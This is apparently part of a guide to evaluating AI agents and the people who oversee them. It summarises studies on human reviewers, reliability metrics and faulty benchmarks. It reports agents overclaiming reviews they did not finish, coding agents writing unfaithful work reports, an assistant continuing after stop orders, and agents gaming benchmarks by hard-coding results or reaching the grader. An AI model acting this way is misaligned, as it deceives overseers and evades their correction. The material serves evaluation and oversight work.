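In each of the five scenarios, an agent is asked to review a collection of files and write a one-page brief. The tasks are to audit the security of a billing service, review a cloud infrastructure configuration, decide whether a payments service is ready for release, check 240 mathematical proofs, and plan a software team's next sprint from 519 documents. The files fit within the context window of every proprietary model tested, so those agents have room to read everything. The agents are also asked to explain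 how they scoped the review, and nothing in the prompt pressures them to lie.

Twelve models, including Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, attempted each scenario 20 times. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, which left 1,140 runs. A program counted a file as touched if a line unique to that file appeared in the tool results. For runs that missed a file, a model judge compared the agent's report with the list of untouched files.

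| Outcome | Runs | Share of all runs | Share of incomplete reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | 32.1% | |
| Missed files and admitted it | 152 | 13.3% | 19.6% |
| Missed files and didn't disclose it | 213 | 18.7% | 27.5% |
| Missed files and claimed a full review | 409 | 35.9% | 52.8% |

The agents left at least one assigned file unread in 67.9 percent of runs. In 80.4 percent of those runs, the review was misleading because the agent either made a false claim or did not mention the unread files. The misleading share ranged from 59 percent for Claude Opus 5 to 96 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna, and more capable models did no better than less capable ones in the same family. Opus 5 falsely claimed a full review 36 times and never stayed silent about unread files, while Grok 4.6 made eight false claims and stayed silent 54 times.

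In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened a single proof but reported reading all 240 in full. A GPT-5.6 Terra run is harder to classify. The agent correctly wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but it had seen text from only 136 of them. Most readers would assume it had reviewed them all. An evaluator who checks only whether each sentence is true would miss this, so the comparison should also list the important facts the agent left out.

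#### Missed defects

Each scenario contained one to four planted defects, such as a fraud alarm whose response was switched off. Agents that touched every file missed 32.4 percent of the defects. Those that stayed silent about a gap in their review missed 42.0 percent, and those that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2 percent.

These figures pool scenarios of different difficulty, so unread files may not explain the whole gap. In a more direct comparison, agents reported 83.2 percent of defects when they had read all the relevant lines and 1.8 percent when they hadn't. Reading the lines wasn't always enough. Some agents that certified a faulty proof restated the wrong step in its correct form, as though they had recalled the standard argument instead of checking the one in the file.

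Smyth and colleagues made the scenarios demanding because simpler collections didn't reliably produce the behaviour, and they refined them mainly against Claude Opus. The 67.9 percent figure is therefore not an estimate for everyday work. The judge gave the same verdict on misleading reporting all eight times for 91 percent of the incomplete reviews, and most of the disagreements were about whether an agent had made a false claim or merely stayed silent. The verdicts could still contain a systematic error.

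#### Whether a good reviewer must open every file

Experienced auditors often work from a sample. An agent that searches a codebase for card numbers may find the dangerous file sooner than one that reads 100 files in order. On this view, leaving files unread is sometimes good judgement, and the benchmark penalises efficiency.

This is a fair objection to treating the 67.9 percent as a failure rate, but it doesn't excuse the misleading reports. The benchmark already counts a single line from a search as contact with a file, and an agent that samples can avoid a misleading verdict by disclosing that it sampled. One Opus 5 run read 74 proofs line by line and said in its report that the main gap was the 113 proofs it had not read in one folder. Agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, 76.8 percent, partly because many of these runs came from the proof review, where the defects were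 hard to spot, but their readers knew that someone still had to check the rest.

The lenient rule also hides some overclaims. A GPT-5.6 Sol run touched all 240 proofs but saw only 57 percent of their lines. It reported reading every proof, and the benchmark counted it as complete. In 17.8 percent of the runs that touched every file, the agent saw less than half of the lines.

The evaluator should therefore decide before the test how much reading the task requires. Finding the lowest total price requires checking every qualifying supplier, but finding three reasonable options doesn't.

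#### Delegating the reading

Smyth and colleagues also ran six of the models another 1,200 times, forbidding subagents in half the runs and requiring them in the other half.

| | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews | 342 of 600 | 195 of 600 |
| Misleading share of incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |
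| Misleading share of all reviews | 46.0% | 30.5% |

Delegation improved the work, so fewer reviews had gaps and misleading reports were less common overall. But the agents were less likely to disclose the gaps that remained, possibly because the main agent sees only what its subagents tell it. Anthropic has acknowledged that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. Evaluators should also collect the subagents' tool calls, since the main agent's log can't show whether the subagents did the reading.

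### Reports from real coding sessions

OverclaimBench uses tasks that its designers wrote, whereas Yang, He and colleagues examined reports from real coding sessions in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (November 2026). They randomly sampled 500 sessions from the public SWE-chat collection and obtained 435 work reports, at most one per session. One researcher compared the claims with the session's records, and another verified the labels. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.2 percent) and three or more in 57. "Unfaithful" covers claims that are false or go beyond what the records support.

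SWE-chat is probably a better guide to ordinary use than OverclaimBench, but its users are early adopters who work in public repositories and chose to share their logs. A company's own rate could be quite different.

To find out what kinds of claims go wrong, the researchers sorted a separate set of 339 claims into four categories with eleven subtypes. In each case, a user had challenged the claim and the agent had conceded.

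| Category | Share | Example | What a reviewer should ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent wrote "Done" after pushing its work to the wrong repository | Which required result do the records establish? |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | It counted 14 pending to-do files when there were ten | What do the records actually show? |
| Faulty explanations | 12.4% | It blamed one audio component for a silence that others could have caused | What rules out the other causes? |
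| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | It called a new release healthy on the basis of a check of the old one | Is this evidence about the right version? |

The shares add up to more than 100 percent because some claims belong to two categories. They also include only errors that a user noticed, so subtle errors are likely to be underrepresented.

The false claims often accompanied real work. The agent in the first example had merged the changes and passed 225 tests before it wrote "Done". A reviewer who saw the test results could easily have accepted the delivery too. After a user challenged a claim, sorting out the problem took an average of 4.3 more user messages and a median of 5.6 minutes of recorded agent time.

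Software can screen reports before a manager reads them. Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that uses the four categories to check each claim against the earlier trajectory. It caught 87.0 percent of the unfaithful claims, and 90.9 percent of its alarms were correct. Given only a one-sentence request, the same model caught 59.7 percent. Because the detector missed about one unfaithful claim in eight, it can direct a reviewer's attention but can't replace the reviewer.

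A score that only penalises false claims would favour an agent that reports almost nothing. Yang and colleagues suggest scoring three reports on the same work: one overstated, one accurate and one so hedged that it hides real progress. A good scoring method should rank the accurate report above the other two.

### Planting a defect for a person to find

The second test puts the reviewer to work on an order that looks fine. For the purchasing manager, it could run like this:

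1. Choose a defect that passes the automatic checks. The order might have the right total and a valid-looking approval number that belongs to an earlier order.
2. Confirm that the defect is findable. A colleague who knows where to look should see it on the screens available to the manager, and should no longer see it after someone repairs the order.
3. Mix the defective orders with correct ones, and don't tell the manager which are which.
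4. Record what the manager opened, flagged and decided, along with the time taken and the manager's confidence in each decision.

Correct orders are essential because a manager who rejects everything would otherwise appear to be an excellent reviewer.

#### Confident reviewers and silent defects

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, ran a similar experiment with 36 people who knew at least basic Python. Each used a coding agent on six short tasks. In two, the agent wrote correct code; in two, it wrote code that visibly failed the supplied checks; and in two, it wrote code that passed the checks but had a silent defect. The instructions warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functionality.

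Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome. They missed the other 43, and in 34 of those cases (79 percent) they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect.

The most useful part of the study shows where the checking failed. In one task, the agent had to total a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

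| Stage reached | Silent-defect tasks |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required checks | 65 of 71 |
| Tested a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways. The largest drop is between the first and second rows, where people reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own code without naming a risk. In five tasks, the participant had evidence of the defect on screen but misread it, much as the agents in the failed runs ignored evidence that contradicted them.

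These reviewers did some extra checking in 92 percent of the tasks, so an activity log would have made them look diligent. Time is a better signal, since participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. It is still ambiguous, because the longer time includes making the repair.

The fix rate rose from 10 of 36 in the first round to 18 of 35 in the second, after participants had seen their first-round results. They checked no more often in the second round but were better at interpreting what they found. A visible failure may also have made them more attentive for a while. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the 1-of-11 figure, so the effect could be much weaker than it looks.

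The tasks were short and had no real consequences, and one participant admitted checking less for that reason. Fix rates varied from 8 to 75 percent depending on the defect, so a company that plants one easy defect, such as a missing price, could conclude that its managers are reliable when they would miss a reused approval number almost every time.

#### A clearer display can mislead too

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, of 12 people each, on improving the interface that reviewers use. The studies used Magentic-UI, an interface for an agent that browses the web.

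The first study looked at the existing display, which lists every step with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. In six of 12 completed attempts, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it, and only three of the six participants noticed.

The second study compared three shorter displays. Participants recognized 39 percent of the wrong answers as wrong when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65 percent when they saw a checklist of requirements and assumptions. This comparison is rough because the displays used different tasks, but participants' explanations are consistent with it. People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable, but a reasonable sequence of steps can include one that the agent carried out badly.

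For the third study, the researchers linked the checklist to the evidence in the full log and compared this new display with the original. Participants had about five minutes per answer, and half of the answers were wrong.

| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
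| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The counts in the second and third rows follow from the published averages. They show that the small gain in accuracy came entirely from two fewer false alarms. Participants caught errors somewhat faster with the new display, but they missed just as many and were more confident about the ones they missed.

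With only 12 people, the estimates are very uncertain. The ranges for accuracy and speed both include no effect, and the range for confidence barely excludes it. The researchers suspect that the green check marks contributed, because they appeared whenever the agent's log listed a requirement as done, even if the log was wrong. If the company adds similar marks to its approval screen, it should base them on the ordering system's records and repeat the planted-defect test. Managers will probably prefer the new screen either way, so their opinion of it isn't good evidence.

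#### Failures that people expect to miss

The defects should reflect what goes wrong in practice, but people's memories are a poor source. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts and identified 6,623 instances where an agent did delegated work in a way its user hadn't expected. They sorted these into 23 categories. Misrepresentation, such as reporting an action the agent never took, made up 17.3 percent.

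They then surveyed 73 experienced users. When asked to recall a failure, only 36 described a specific one, and those failures covered 14 of the 23 categories. After the users read short scenarios, every category was recognised from experience by at least one of them. A company that asks its managers what the purchasing agents get wrong should therefore show them concrete cases first.

The users rated each failure for how serious it was and how easy it would be to notice. They expected more serious categories of failure to be harder to notice, with a rank correlation of −0.61. Bypassing a security control, acting without asking and misreporting completed work were in the serious, hard-to-notice group. People who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious and easier to notice than those who had only imagined it.

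These ratings are opinions about what people would notice, not measurements of what they did notice, and each category had only 14 to 17 raters. Still, they suggest that counts of reported incidents will over-represent visible failures. A purchasing manager will hear about an agent that loops for an hour but may never learn that an agent skipped an approval. Planted defects should therefore mostly be failures that are hard to notice.

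### How much companies rely on review, and what it costs

Many companies depend on this kind of review. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) surveyed 306 practitioners, including 86 with deployed systems. According to the summary in Wang and colleagues' study of failed runs, 68 percent of the systems took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74 percent relied mainly on human evaluation. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) attributes this to caution among developers who don't yet trust agents to run for longer. The survey is a year old, and agents now handle much longer tasks, so the ten-step figure has probably changed more than the reliance on human evaluation.

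Longer runs make that reliance harder to justify. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), checking only outputs doesn't reliably catch agents' errors, and people need to supervise while the system is running. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) adds that review capacity doesn't grow just because agents can produce more work. If the purchasing agents go from 20 orders a day to 200, the manager still has the same eight-hour day to review them.

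*READY or Not*, the deployment method that includes oversight in the evaluation, measures how much human review a system needs. Wang and colleagues cite two systems from it whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. Reaching the same 76 percent reliability target required people to review 39.2 percent of cases for one system and 29.6 percent for the other. A company choosing on accuracy alone would have missed this large difference in staffing.

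These figures also depend on how good the reviewers are, which the method takes as an assumption. When *READY or Not* lowered the assumed success rate of human review from 90 to 80 percent, the average share of cases needing review rose by 23 percentage points, and no policy that still let agents handle some cases could exceed 77.5 percent reliability. A simplified calculation shows why the effect is so large. Let $a$ be the agents' success rate without review, $h$ the success rate with review, and $Y$ the target. If the company picks cases for review at random, the share it must review is

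$$r = \frac{Y - a}{h - a}$$

With $a = 0.70$ and $Y = 0.76$, the company has to review 30 percent of orders if $h$ is 0.90 and 60 percent if $h$ is 0.80. A real policy would send the doubtful orders to reviewers first and need less review. The planted-defect test gives the company evidence about $h$.

Having a person review every action may be less safe than having them review only some. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who becomes more likely to approve requests without looking as they pile up, so a dangerous action can get through even when the agent correctly stops to ask. In the model, safety peaks when the system sends the reviewer only some of the actions, because routine requests use up attention the reviewer needs for dangerous ones. This result comes from simulation on real data, not from observing people, so it is more a reason to measure reviewer fatigue than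 a guide to how many requests to send.

### What to measure

The test should report at least five things:

| Measure | In the purchasing test |
|---|---|
| Detection rate | Share of defective orders that the manager flags |
| False alarm rate | Share of correct orders that the manager flags |
| Time to detection | Time from opening the report to flagging the defect |
| Workload | Minutes per order, and orders per day |
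| Stop margin | Time left between the stop taking effect and the harmful action |

#### Detection and false alarms

The share of errors that reviewers catch is best read alongside the share of correct outputs they wrongly dispute. *EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and asked experts to check the ratings. The experts caught 44 percent of the errors and wrongly disputed 10 percent of the correct ratings. They caught 55 percent of the largest errors but only 29 percent of the smallest.

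Suppose the purchasing manager reviews 1,000 orders, 20 of them defective, and catches defects and raises false alarms at the same rates. The manager would flag about nine of the defective orders and, with a 10 percent false alarm rate, 98 of the correct ones. Eleven defective orders would get through. Only about one flag in 12 would be right, so after a few weeks the manager might reasonably start to ignore suspicions.

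The experts in the video study also rarely changed their own ratings after spotting an error. The evaluator should therefore record whether a manager flags an order separately from whether they block it, because a manager may write "approval number looks odd" and still release the order.

#### Time and workload

More checking usually finds more errors but takes longer. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) measured this with an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked drafts against companies' financial statements. It caught none of the planted errors with no lookups, 32 percent with one, 48 percent with three and all of them with nine. Human reviewers may not improve at the same rate, but an evaluator can measure how many more errors they catch with more time by varying the time allowed per order.

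The result can then inform how much review is worth paying for. If a check costs $c$, catches a share $d$ of defects, and an escaped defect costs $C$, checking every order pays when the share of defective orders exceeds

$$q = \frac{c}{dC}$$

If a check takes ten minutes and a defect takes 20 hours to undo, checking every order saves time only when more than 0.8 percent of orders are defective, assuming the check catches every defect. If it catches 40 percent of them, the threshold rises to 2.1 percent. When the defect rate is below the threshold, the company would do better to check only the riskier orders or to make the check more effective.

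The evaluator should also compare how often managers catch defects early and late in a shift, and at different volumes of orders. The number of approvals per day is not very informative by itself. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends asking how deep the review went, how many defects escaped and whether the review ever changed a decision. If a manager has approved 2,000 orders in a row, the agents may be excellent or the manager may have stopped reading. The evaluator can distinguish between the two by planting defects and checking whether the manager catches them.

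Most of the evidence on human reviewers comes from artificial exercises lasting minutes. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee agents in real work. A company should run at least part of its test on an ordinary working day, with the interruptions and deadlines its managers face.

#### Stopping in time

Detecting a problem helps only if the manager can still prevent the harm. Let $t_d$ be the time needed to notice the problem, $t_o$ the time to issue a stop order, and $t_e$ the time until the agents actually stop. If the harmful action comes $t_h$ after the warning sign appears, the stop margin is

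$$t_h - (t_d + t_o + t_e)$$

and the order must arrive with a positive margin to work. The participants with the better display took nearly four minutes to find an error. If the purchasing manager needs four minutes and the buying agent places its order 90 seconds after the summary appears, even an instant stop button will be too late. The company would have to make the order wait for release, or make the manager's review much faster.

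Evaluators should also test whether agents stop when told to. The assistant that deleted Summer Yue's email carried on after several orders to stop, so evaluators shouldn't assume that a stop order worked because someone sent it. In a good test, the evaluator sends stop orders at different moments, such as while a tool call is running, just after compaction and while subagents are at work. The evaluator then measures the time from each stop order to the last action and counts any purchases made after it. If the agents confirm that they have stopped, the evaluator should check that against the log too.

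## Estimating failure rates and checking the test itself

Agents that obey all ten stop orders in a test may still be unreliable. Agents that ignore one stop order in four would obey ten in a row about 6 percent of the time. More runs would reduce this uncertainty, but they wouldn't fix a faulty test, such as one whose grader counts a late stop as a success.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

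An agent can succeed at a task in one run and fail at the same task in the next. Models choose their words partly at random, and tiny differences in computation can change a result even when a developer turns that randomness off. If an agent succeeds with probability $p$ each time and the runs are independent, its chances over $k$ runs are

$$\text{at least one success} = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad \text{all successes} = p^k$$

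Pass@k is the chance that an agent succeeds at least once in k runs, and pass^k is the chance that it succeeds in all k. An agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time is almost certain to succeed at least once in five runs, but has a 59 percent chance of succeeding in all five. Pass@k suits a programmer who can run an agent several times and keep the version that works, while a company that uses an agent to place real orders needs pass^k.

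*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) proposed the stricter measure along with a customer-service benchmark. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, succeeded on fewer than half of the tasks, and on fewer than a quarter of the retail tasks when it had to succeed in all eight attempts.

Today's models are far better, but the gap remains even on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8 percent when they had to be right across repeated tries and variants. The drop would probably be smaller on ordinary easy questions, because each group started from a question that at least one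 model had already got wrong. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, so the result is weak evidence about agents that work only with text.

Two agents with the same average success rate can also differ in how predictable their failures are. Suppose two purchasing agents each succeed in 90 percent of runs across 100 kinds of order, and an evaluator runs each kind five times. The first agent has a 90 percent chance of success on every kind, so it gets all five runs right on about 59 kinds. The second always succeeds on 90 kinds and always fails on the other ten. The second agent is much easier to supervise, because the company can send those ten kinds of order to a person. The evaluator can tell the two apart only by running each kind of order several times and reporting the results for each kind separately.

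Comparing systems on single runs is also unreliable, and a three-point lead could easily be luck. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) cites an analysis of 60,000 SWE-bench Verified runs in which a single-run score varied by up to 6.0 points depending on which run the analysts picked.

### Whether reliability keeps up with accuracy

The most thorough attempt to measure reliability separately from accuracy is *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by researchers at Princeton University. They borrowed four dimensions from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and divided them into twelve metrics:

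| Dimension | What the metrics compare |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcomes, types of action, order of actions, and cost across repeated runs |
| Robustness | Accuracy before and after tool failures, changes of data format, and rewording of the instructions |
| Predictability | The agent's stated confidence and its actual success, using three different scores |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a constraint, and how serious the violations are |

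The researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model made five attempts at each of 165 research questions from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. In further runs, the researchers reworded the instructions, changed the data formats, or made tools fail with a probability of 20 percent.

If an agent succeeds on a task in a share $\hat{p}$ of its runs, its outcome consistency on that task is

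$$(2\hat{p}-1)^2$$

An agent that succeeds in all five attempts scores 1, one that succeeds in four scores 0.36, and one that succeeds in three scores 0.04. An agent that fails all five also scores 1, so a perfectly consistent agent may never succeed.

Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* has the latest results, which use a corrected version of this formula. The earlier version gave zero to any task on which the five outcomes weren't all the same, so four successes out of five looked as erratic as three. Four readers independently spotted the mistake. These are the scores of four of the 15 agents, where 1 is best:

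| Agent | Accuracy | Overall reliability | Consistency | Does confidence separate successes from failures? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most reliable | 74.6% | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Most accurate | 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| A much weaker agent | 27.6% | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Least accurate | 16.7% | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

The researchers conclude that reliability has improved much less than accuracy over 24 months of model releases. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable. Part of this difference comes from the scale, because the overall reliability score has less room to rise than accuracy does. The least accurate agent already scores 0.69 for reliability, and most agents are close to the maximum for robustness. The individual metrics are more informative than the overall score.

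The last column matters most for oversight. It gives the chance that the agent was more confident in a randomly chosen success than in a randomly chosen failure, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The most accurate agent scored 0.54. A purchasing manager who reviewed only the orders in which this agent had low confidence would miss nearly as many bad ones as if they had picked the same number at random.

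Agents also tended to take the same types of action from run to run but in a different order. This is harmless in many jobs, but a purchasing agent that asks for approval after placing the order has broken the rule. Most agents handled failing tools well but were more sensitive to the wording of their instructions.

Each benchmark used only one harness, and the newest models of late 2026 aren't included. The overall score excludes safety by design, because an average could hide a rare catastrophe.

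### What a clean record can prove

Suppose the purchasing agents never skip an approval in $n$ independent runs. Their true violation rate could still be above zero. The usual 95 percent upper limit is the rate $u$ at which a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance:

$$(1-u)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad u = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Runs without a violation | Upper limit on the true rate |
|---|---|
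| 10 | 26% |
| 27 | 10.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

For larger $n$, $3/n$ is a good approximation. The second row applies to each model in ConstraintRot, since each had 27 runs with the rule visible and broke it in none of them. For the purchasing agents, only orders above the approval limit count towards $n$.

With a failure rate of 1 percent and 100 large orders a month, the chance of at least one unapproved order in any given month is 63 percent. Whether the company can accept that risk depends on how much damage such an order could do.

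Requiring a perfect record also fails many agents that meet the limit. Agents with a true violation rate of 0.5 percent, half the limit, have only a 22 percent chance of getting through 299 runs without a violation. A longer test can allow for a few violations. To show a rate below 1 percent, the evaluator needs 473 runs if one contains a violation and 628 if two do. The evaluator should choose the number of runs and the number of permitted violations beforehand, because adding runs after each failure until the results look acceptable will approve bad systems more often than the intended 5 percent.

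#### Why repeats of the same task count for less

These calculations assume that each run is an independent trial. Thirty runs of the same monitor order are not independent, because whatever makes the agents follow the approval rule in the first run, such as a clearly worded request, is also present in the other 29.

A common correction uses the correlation $\rho$ between runs of the same task. With $m$ runs per task, $n$ runs are worth about

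$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Here is what 300 clean runs would show if $\rho$ were 0.5:

| Design | Equivalent independent runs | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 300 different orders, once each | 300 | 1.0% |
| 100 orders, three times each | 150 | 2.0% |
| 10 orders, 30 times each | 19 | 14% |

The correction is rough, and a clean record contains no information about $\rho$ because every run had the same outcome. A cautious evaluator can assume that $\rho$ is 1 and count tasks instead of runs. ConstraintRot's 27 runs covered nine tasks, so counting tasks would raise the upper limit from 10.5 to 28 percent.

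It is therefore usually better to test more kinds of order, with only a few repeats of each to measure consistency. The orders should differ in ways that might matter, such as the wording of the rule, its position in the request and the length of the supplier pages. Hundreds of orders made by changing only the price in a template may all pass or fail for the same reason. Even a large and varied test can't reveal failures in situations it leaves out. For example, a thousand orders in dollars won't show whether the agents mishandle the limit when a supplier quotes in euros.

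### When doing nothing earns a good score

More runs can't correct a test that scores results incorrectly. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) audited ten popular agent benchmarks. An agent that returned an empty response to every task passed 38 percent of τ-bench's airline tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o.

The reason is that 38 percent of those tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that can't be changed under the airline's policy. A good agent looks up the booking, applies the policy and refuses. The benchmark checks whether the database is unchanged, so an agent that does nothing also passes.

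Zhu and colleagues distinguish two conditions for a sound test. Task validity means that an agent can succeed only if it has the ability in question. The empty agent shows that the airline tasks lack task validity. Outcome validity means that a passing grade indicates success. Seven of the ten benchmarks had problems with task validity, and seven had problems with outcome validity.

Some errors made agents look worse than they were. In OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use, 13 of the 46 tasks in the browser section broke because websites had changed, which lowered one agent's score in that section by 28 points.

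An evaluator can find many such faults by running agents whose correct score is obvious in advance. For the purchasing test, these could be an agent that does nothing, one that asks for approval every time, and one that follows a script with the right answer to each task. If the agent that does nothing passes any case except those where the right action is to hold back, the test has a fault. The scripted agent should pass everything, so any failure points to a broken task or a grading mistake.

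#### Scores from shortcuts

Agents can also score points without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, had a coding agent search ten benchmarks for ways to do this. It got near-perfect scores on nine without solving any tasks. It found 219 flaws, and common ones were that the agent being tested shared an environment with the grader, or that the grader trusted output the agent could change.

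This proves that false scores were possible, not that published scores were false. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, looked for shortcuts in 2,385 recorded runs from 15 benchmarks. They found evidence of them in 67.0 percent of the runs on one benchmark, Frontier Science. They measure the effect as

$$G = S_{\text{exploit}} - S_{\text{intended}}$$

the score with the shortcut minus the score for doing the task as intended. In their paired comparisons, $G$ ranged from 0.45 to 1.00.

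An agent that takes a shortcut typically gets a high score with little sign of work in its trajectory. Wang and colleagues offer benchmark designers a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions, many about keeping the agent away from the grader. At the invented company, the most important question is whether the agents can write to the approval records. If they can, an agent could pass the approval check by creating the approval itself.

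### How SWE-bench Verified wore out

A test that was good when it came out can become less useful as models improve. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in 2024 as a cleaned-up version of SWE-bench, after experts reviewed 1,699 programming problems and kept 500. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on it.

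Engineers re-examined 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and found serious faults in 59.4 percent of them. Some tests required a particular function name that wasn't in the problem description, so they rejected correct solutions. Others checked for features that the description didn't specify.

The engineers looked only at problems that a model had trouble with, so the 59.4 percent doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But they found 82 faulty problems, which is 16 percent of the 500. The best published score at the time was 80.9 percent, which left 19.1 percent of the problems unsolved. A model that failed every faulty problem and solved nearly everything else would already be close to the best published score, so further gains would be weak evidence of better programming skill.

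The problems had also leaked into training data. Every frontier model OpenAI tested could reproduce the official solution or exact details of the description for some problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the reviewers considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. When a model solves a task that can't be solved from the information it was given, that is a strong sign it has seen the answer. An evaluator can check by giving the model only a task's name or a short excerpt and asking for the rest.

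OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, but scores on Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of Pro's tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a guide to how the group runs the older benchmark, now labels that benchmark "Flawed". Epoch blocks network access during the test and deletes each project's later history, which contains the human solution.

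Company tests wear out too. Even orders that the evaluator has kept from the developer need replacing once the developer has seen the results.

### What the logs contain

Many of these faults show up only when someone reads the trajectories. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks, 21,730 runs in total, at a cost of about $40,000. They used a language model to search some of the logs for specific kinds of behaviour. The main search covered 1,634 runs on three benchmarks, about 8 percent of the total, and people checked a sample of what the model flagged.

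Some successes weren't genuine. In eight cases, an agent found the benchmark's answers online, and other agents hard-coded plausible results to pass the tests. The agent also wasn't really to blame for some failures, since in roughly 40 percent of the failed tasks it ran into an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file. The logs also contained behavior that isn't reflected in a score of zero, such as booking a flight with the wrong credit card.

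Kapoor and colleagues found a flaw in their own set-up only after they had paid for the runs. One harness for τ-bench gave the agent worked examples to imitate, and some of these were actual test questions, so the researchers had to discard the results.

The same university's reliability study had a similar problem. When the researchers audited their harness, they found that agents could open a file containing the correct GAIA answers and visit websites hosting copies of them. The tracker's latest results come from a version that blocks access to both. The researchers also found tasks that agents could not complete because a software component for reading spreadsheets was missing.

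Grading errors can also hide progress. According to the website of Princeton University's HAL leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.5 scored much higher on one benchmark after the team switched harnesses and corrected a few grading errors by hand. The team now considers that benchmark solved.

An evaluator with limited time should read some successes, some failures and every result that seems odd, such as an agent that fails easy orders but handles hard ones. This is cheapest after a small pilot, before paying for 299 runs.

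### When graders disagree

If a model grades the runs, its errors become part of the measured failure rate. The grader may be unreliable if it gives the same run different verdicts when grading it again, or if its verdicts differ from human graders' verdicts.

*LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark of everyday interactions between people and robots, includes both checks. Its model grader rescored 273 recorded episodes and reached the same outcome each time. On a sample of individual criteria, it agreed with the majority of three human annotators about 90 percent of the time, with a kappa of about 0.8. The annotators agreed with one another about as often.

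Reviewers agreed less in OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro. Investigating agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 tasks to be broken, while human engineers judged 249 to be broken. For the kinds of fault that the agents reported, the engineers' judgements overlapped in 74 percent of cases. The biggest difference was over tests that let incomplete solutions pass, which the engineers reported more than twice as often. When one group reports a fault much more often than the other, averaging their verdicts can hide the fact that one group is missing real faults, so it is better to examine the disputed cases and find out who was right.

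Overall agreement is a poor guide when violations are rare. If the purchasing agents skip approval in 1 percent of runs, a grader that never flags anything agrees with a perfect human 99 percent of the time. The evaluator needs two separate figures: the share $s$ of real violations that the grader catches, and the share $f$ of clean runs that it wrongly flags. With a true violation rate of $r$, it will flag a share

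$$q = rs + (1-r)f, \quad \text{so} \quad r = \frac{q-f}{s-f}$$

Suppose $r$ is 1 percent, $s$ is 90 percent and $f$ is 2 percent. The grader flags about 2.9 percent of runs, nearly three times the true rate, and fewer than a third of its flags are correct. A person should therefore check every flag before counting it as a failure.

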